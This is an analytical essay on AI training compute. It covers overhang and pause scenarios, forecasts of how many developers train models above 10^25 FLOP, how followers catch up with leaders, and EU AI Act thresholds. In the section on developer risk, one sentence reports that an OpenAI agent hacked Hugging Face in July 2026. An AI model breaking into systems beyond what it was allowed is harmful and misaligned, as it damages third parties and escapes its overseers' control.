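Spare capacity goes to customers with more profitable uses for it than GPT-4-scale training, as Colossus 1 shows. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the site in 2024 to train its Grok models. By May 2026 xAI had agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for a total of up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 could have done about 18 GPT-4-scale runs a month instead.

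A start-up has to outbid customers like that, though it needs far less chip time. A GPT-4-scale run of 10.8 million GPU-hours is less than 0.1% of what the world's AI chips could supply in one month at the end of 2025. A hundred such runs in a year would use less than 1% of the annual supply and would hardly raise the rent for anyone else. But the start-up still pays the market price, however many chips exist. This is Stein-Perlman's point that the relevant stock is what a particular developer can afford, rather than the global supply.

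Bidding for computing capacity may become harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and expects chip production or investment to limit growth before then. But the two companies would probably have to outbid other users to reach those shares.

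Falling demand would help start-ups more than another increase in the number of chips would. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic decided to give back to SpaceX would be enough for six GPT-4-scale runs at once, each taking about 55 days. At SpaceX's asking price of about $5 per chip-hour, however, each run would cost $54 million. Returned chips would become a bargain only if owners had trouble renting them out. H100s might then become especially cheap for training, because customers who run models would gain more from the better memory and links of newer chips.

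### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

A government could also create an overhang by limiting training. If it banned runs above a certain size for several years while companies kept buying chips, developers could start much larger runs as soon as the ban ended, and several years of progress might arrive in a few months. Some people therefore argue that a pause meant to make AI safer could make it less safe.

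In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman sets out two simple models of what happens after the pause ends. Developers either catch up to where they would have been without the pause, or resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to be somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

The difference depends partly on whether a developer can skip intermediate training runs. Stein-Perlman asked in 2023 whether a leading lab could quickly do a run of 10^28 FLOP, more than 450 times the size of GPT-4's, without wasting most of the extra computation. By late 2026, Colossus 2 had enough chips to do it in about five months at 50% utilisation. Hardware is now less of an obstacle, but the run would go better if the developer had already learned from one a tenth of the size. A pause would prevent developers from gaining that experience. It would also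 reduce the revenue, investment and help from better AI tools that normally speed up the next model, so developers would be unlikely to catch up fully afterwards.

How the pause ends matters just as much. The danger of a sudden jump arises if a court strikes down the limit, a government repeals it out of fear of a rival, or developers find a way round it. A permanent limit that nobody can evade creates no such jump, however many chips pile up. Stein-Perlman suggests raising the limit gradually or replacing it with safety tests of large training runs, rather than letting it expire on a fixed date.

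#### Looking for precedents

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023) describes Jeffrey Heninger's search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. He looked for cases where an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and a burst of catch-up growth followed.

The closest match to a hardware overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to the earlier trend before progress paused again. Few people were spending much money on such cars, so the case is weak evidence about an industry as rich as AI.

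Progress in optical cables also stopped and then caught up, but it stopped because the next generation required three technical changes at once. Alcohol Prohibition in the United States is a closer parallel to a temporary ban, but Heninger could find no good cost data, and Americans drank less after it ended than before it began.

Readers suggested another case, the treaty that limited battleships after the First World War. The US Navy expanded enormously once the limits were gone, especially in aircraft carriers. Heninger found that the tonnage data were unreliable, apparently off by a factor of ten in places. The United States was also fighting a world war by then, which explains the shipbuilding better than stored-up technology does.

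Heninger concludes that catch-up growth is at least uncommon, and offers several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting rules. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed a year later under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not all come back. Finally, a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips, because AI companies are among the main buyers.

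One objection, from a reply published by AI Impacts, is that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical search. People have also rarely stopped an important technology and then let it resume freely, so the lack of examples of catching up is only moderate evidence that AI wouldn't do so.

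Heninger's argument about chip demand has become weaker for a pause that limits only large training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving users in 2025. Such a pause would still allow companies to serve users and run many smaller experiments, so they would still have reason to buy chips. If the largest data centre kept doubling in capacity every seven months, it would have 11 times the capacity after a two-year pause. Growth would probably be slower, since customers pay partly for better models, but I expect a limit on training alone to leave a considerable stock of chips ready for larger runs, though a ban on all AI development would leave a much smaller one.

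A limit on training compute would also help smaller developers while it lasted. Stein-Perlman warns that it would use up the top labs' lead and leave more developers close to the frontier. The top labs couldn't pull ahead by training larger models, while a start-up below the limit could keep scaling until it caught up with them.

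## How many developers can train such models

The best public record of who has trained models at this scale is a list by Epoch AI that stops in the middle of 2025. It includes 33 models from 12 developers that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, about half of GPT-4's total. Epoch AI found them by searching recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

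| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest run with an estimate (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 22 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 7.1 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.0 |
| Meta | 2 | 2.5 |
| Google | 6 | 2.4 |
| Zhipu | 2 | 1.7 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 1.2 |
| Mistral | 2 | 1.0 |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 0.9 |
| Aramco | 1 | 0.5 |
| Huawei | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inflection | 2 | 0.5 |

The top eight developers had matched the computation used to train GPT-4. Of these, only Mistral and Zhipu resemble the start-ups that people had in mind in 2023. Anthropic and xAI were also young companies, but they had raised many billions of dollars. Aramco is Saudi Arabia's state oil company, so a developer with enough money doesn't need to be in the technology business.

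These figures are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It gives no number for eight models, which it includes because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. It lists another 22 models that probably fell below 10^25 FLOP but might not have. The 33 also include OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that OpenAI probably built on an existing base model, so there may have been fewer than 33 separate large training runs.

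Nobody seems to have published a reliable newer list, and making one has become harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Without those numbers, outsiders can't use either of the usual formulas for training compute. The closest thing to an update is *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

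### Two forecasts

Two groups tried to forecast the count in 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computation available for AI. Past data suggested it was growing 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis put future growth at 3.4-fold. They gave the slower rate three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

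The next step is to divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, and models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of all training computation. Models in the next tenfold range down used about 9%. Each of these needed roughly a tenth as much computation as a model in the top range, so the two ranges contained about the same number of models.

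The result also depends on how much of the year's training computation goes into the single largest run. Kumar and Manning varied this share between 5% and 50%. At most two developers can do a run that takes 50% of the total, and at most twenty can do one that takes 5%. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values and reported the median and the range containing 90% of the results.

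| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The other forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), starts with the largest training run. It projects that run's compute by multiplying investment in the largest cluster by hardware price-performance and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The forecast then estimates how many notable models will appear each year and how many will come within a factor of ten of the largest. It uses past data to distribute the remaining models over smaller sizes.

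Three of the six inputs differ between Epoch AI's scenarios, and the results differ enormously:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
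| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI considers the aggressive scenario unlikely. Training alone would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while most forecasts of demand from all AI are around 100 gigawatts.

The two median forecasts for the start of 2027 are close, at 24 and 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, but for the start of 2028 they are 47 and 80. The similarity for 2027 is weak evidence that either forecast is right, because both groups took their past data from the same Epoch AI database of notable models. That database also omits many smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them met its standard for notability.

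Every true count for 2020 to 2023 fell within the range that Kumar and Manning's method "predicted", but they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so this mainly shows that it can describe the past. For 2024, they predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. This is stronger evidence, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

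### The forecasts against events

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 by the middle of 2025. Another nine in the second half of the year would have brought it to 42, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 45.

The largest models are harder to match with the forecasts. In the 23 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok-3, the largest training run grew 22-fold, almost exactly fivefold a year. At that pace it would have reached about 9×10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Yet in a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

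Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to reasoning training, which had begun to deliver similar improvements for far less money. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed roughly half of them for three months to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

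If You's claim was right, no model has yet been trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, and a count of zero is within Kumar and Manning's range. But Colossus 2 now has enough chips to complete such a run in about 16 days at 50% utilisation, and a developer that no longer publishes its training details could have finished one without outsiders knowing.

Two of the forecasts' inputs have also been lower than assumed. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Kumar and Manning assumed that the computation used would grow 4.1-fold a year. Stanford HAI also counted 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, whereas in Epoch AI's median scenario the number of notable models with known training compute rises 18% a year. Some of the decline will disappear as Epoch AI adds late entries to its database. Even so, the lower half of Kumar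 and Manning's range, about 50 to 80 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, looks more likely than the upper half.

### From models to developers

The number of models is a poor guide to the number of developers, because the leaders release so many. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95 notable models of all sizes, according to Stanford HAI.

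The twelve developers on the list had trained an average of 2.75 models each. If that ratio held, Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models for the end of 2026 would mean 28 developers, and their figure of 165 for 2028 would mean 60. The ratio will probably rise, since the leaders keep releasing new models while developers such as Inflection drop out. If it rose to five, there would be 15 developers in 2026 and 33 in 2028.

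An estimated 15 to 30 developers have passed 10^25 FLOP as of late 2026. In the middle of 2025, two-thirds of the developers above that level had reached GPT-4's 2.1×10^25. If the proportion is still about the same, 10 to 20 have done a full GPT-4-scale run. Many more companies and governments could pay the total cost of $51 million to $330 million but have no reason to.

More developers have trained GPT-4-level models, and they are harder to count. In March 2024, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) listed models from four vendors that had come near or passed GPT-4's test scores in the previous four weeks. DeepSeek and Arcee have since roughly matched GPT-4 with far too little computation to appear on a list that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

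Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would include both, but also many models that are worse than GPT-4. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database already had 19 models above that level, compared with four above 10^25, and few of the 19 could match GPT-4. Training compute alone can't distinguish a good small model from one trained inefficiently. There could plausibly be several dozen developers of GPT-4-capable models in late 2026, but this is a guess.

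### Why followers catch up with old models and not with new ones

Pilz and colleagues explain the spread of AI capabilities with a simple formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, is hardware price-performance, which turns dollars into operations. The outer function, f_a, is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps leading developers as much as any others.

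Falling costs can greatly increase the number of developers able to train a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, a dollar buys about four times as much effective training each year. The table compares a hypothetical follower that spends $1 million on each model with a leader that spends $64 million. It shows how much effective training each gets, as a multiple of what $1 million bought at the start.

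| | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, spending $1 million | 1 | 64 |
| Leader, spending a constant $64 million | 64 | 4,096 |
| Leader, raising its spending 2.4-fold a year | 64 | about 57,000 |

After three years, the follower can train the model that only the leader could train at the start. If the leader keeps its spending constant, it is still 64 times ahead, and the follower is still three years behind.

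Leaders have increased their spending. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that at this rate the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. With that growth, the leader in the example ends up almost 900 times ahead, and the follower needs nearly five years to reach the leader's current level.

Renting H100s for a GPT-4-scale run cost about $30 million in October 2026. On the same assumptions, repeating Grok 4's run would cost about $690 million, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion. Those sums are small for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In that quarter, Anthropic spent about $30 million, the cost of the GPT-4-scale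 run, every seven hours.

Leaders have other advantages that the formula leaves out. They can keep their best training methods secret, so followers learn of them only through leaks, departing employees or their own research. Google and some others also design their own chips and probably pay less for computation. But followers can train on the output of the leaders' models, which saves them much of the work.

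### When the gap closes

The performance effect stops helping leaders once a task has no room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more would barely improve them. Pilz and colleagues point out that a practical ceiling can come much earlier. If a language model that filters abusive messages already catches nearly all of them, a better model would add little. On such tasks, a follower that has reached GPT-4's level may have caught up permanently.

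*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the returns to extra computation shrink so fast that models trained on small budgets will approach the performance of the best models, even if the leading developers' computation grows exponentially faster.

A simplified version of the Chinchilla formula shows how this could happen. If a developer balances model size and data well, the model's prediction error depends on its effective training compute C:

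L = E + K/C^γ

E is still the error that always remains, and K and γ are constants. The difference between a follower and a leader is then

K/C_follower^γ − K/C_leader^γ

Even a leader with unlimited computation can only reduce the second term to zero, so the gap can never be larger than K/C_follower^γ, which shrinks as the follower's computation grows. DeepMind's fitted constants give a γ of about 0.15. If the follower's effective computation grows fourfold a year, the largest possible gap falls by about 19% a year and halves about every three years.

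The argument is weak where it infers what a model can do from its prediction error, because a small difference in error can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time and another 99.99%. The difference would be hard to notice on a single step, but on a task of 1,000 steps that must all be right, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. The second can also handle tasks ten times as long before its success rate drops to half.

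Whether models converge therefore depends partly on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up, notes that accuracy on a benchmark must converge eventually because no model can score more than 100%. The length of task a model can complete has no such limit, so a leader could in principle stay far ahead on it. But it would be hard to do so just by letting the model compute for longer on each task. The evidence so far shows that this brings sharply diminishing returns, both for task length and for Elo, a rating that compares models head to head.

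Competition can also make a small lead valuable. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading and lawsuits, where being slightly better than the opponent may decide the outcome. In such fields, customers will pay for the best model even if the second-best is nearly as good.

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If effective computation per dollar grows fourfold a year, that delay corresponds to only a twofold difference in effective computation. Z.ai's budget is smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's by much more than a factor of two, so a forecast based only on training budgets would have predicted a much longer delay. GLM-5.3 may have gained a lot from imitating stronger models, or the tests may overstate its ability.

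### Access without training

Open-weight models at GPT-4's scale have been available since July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. Users don't need many chips to run a downloaded model. Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 400 of the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Renting that server costs about $22 an hour at the October 2026 price.

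A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can block abusive customers, add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Once parameters are published, nobody can recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues recommend giving the parameters of the most advanced models only to trusted researchers, although they grant that open release lets many more outsiders examine a model. A competitor or a government could also steal a model's parameters and get the capability without paying for any of the training.

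Most developers of notable models now withhold the parameters. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available only through the developer's API, the most common form of release, followed by unrestricted open weights. But a capability spreads once a single developer publishes the parameters of a model that has it, so the most open developer's choices matter more than the average developer's.

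### A fixed legal threshold and a growing number of models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must tell the European Commission about the model and assess and reduce any "systemic risks". The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, examine a model and its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

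The unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list. With 77 models, each person would have about two to evaluate, and with 165, four or five. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff by 2030. In October 2026 the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

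The legal workload will differ from the forecasts. Kumar and Manning note that the rules don't cover models that developers keep out of the EU, and may not cover video generators. But the workload could also be larger than forecast, because the forecasts leave out companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and these companies may take on duties of their own.

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026. Raising the threshold tenfold would reduce the number of models covered only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's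 median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, about as many as they forecast above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number steadier. If the rules covered only new models within a factor of ten of the largest one to date, Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A small office could supervise that many. But the rules would also release a model from supervision merely because someone else had trained a bigger one. This makes sense only if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, and a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one appears.

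Either kind of threshold would miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large, but the Act has a partial remedy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission may designate an unreported model as a systemic risk if it learns of it. But it must first find the model, which will get harder for a small office as the number of capable developers grows.

Regulators could monitor the chips instead. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their large customers are and watch for suspicious activity. This could work for training runs near the frontier, which few sites can host. It would work less well for a run as small as Arcee's, and hardly at all for someone retraining a downloaded model on a few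 servers.

### Whether more GPT-4-level developers add to the risk

There is a good argument that additional developers of GPT-4-level models add very little risk. Someone who wants to misuse such a model can already download one, so a thirtieth company able to train one gives them nothing new. The more serious incidents have involved much newer systems. Stan reports, for example, that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That fits Pilz and colleagues' expectation that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the developers that spend the most.

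The argument holds for a copy of GPT-4, but not for every model a company could train with the same amount of computation. If training efficiency has improved 1.57-fold a year since August 2022, a run of 2×10^25 FLOP in December 2026 can match one that used about seven times as much computation in August 2022. If the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved every eight months, the multiple is 90. A start-up that uses as much computation today as GPT-4 did should therefore get a far more capable model, and reinforcement learning may improve it further. GPT-4 turned out to be manageable, but each year that becomes a weaker reason for regulators to ignore such developers.

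Falling costs will also give more developers access to whatever the leaders build next. A dangerous capability that only three companies have today could be within reach of thirty in a few years, and thirty companies would find it much harder to agree on precautions. The chance that at least one developer makes a serious mistake also rises with the number of developers, unless newcomers are much more careful than the companies they follow. For illustration, if each developer had an independent 2% chance of a serious mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 22% with 12 developers and 70% with 60.

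The period before a capability spreads gives others a chance to prepare. Pilz and colleagues propose that leading developers warn governments about dangerous capabilities early and use their better models for defence. In cybersecurity, for example, a leader's model could find and help fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Defence may be harder in biology, since a better model can't necessarily produce a cure for a harmful agent that a weaker one helped design. For biology, they suggest controls on physical inputs, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

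Some dangerous tools may take too little compute to appear in a count of large training runs. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, about 200,000 times less than GPT-4. For general-purpose models, the lag between open-weight and the best closed models in cybersecurity, six to seven months, is probably more useful for planning defences than the number of large training runs. Software companies have about half a year to fix the flaws that the best closed models can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too.
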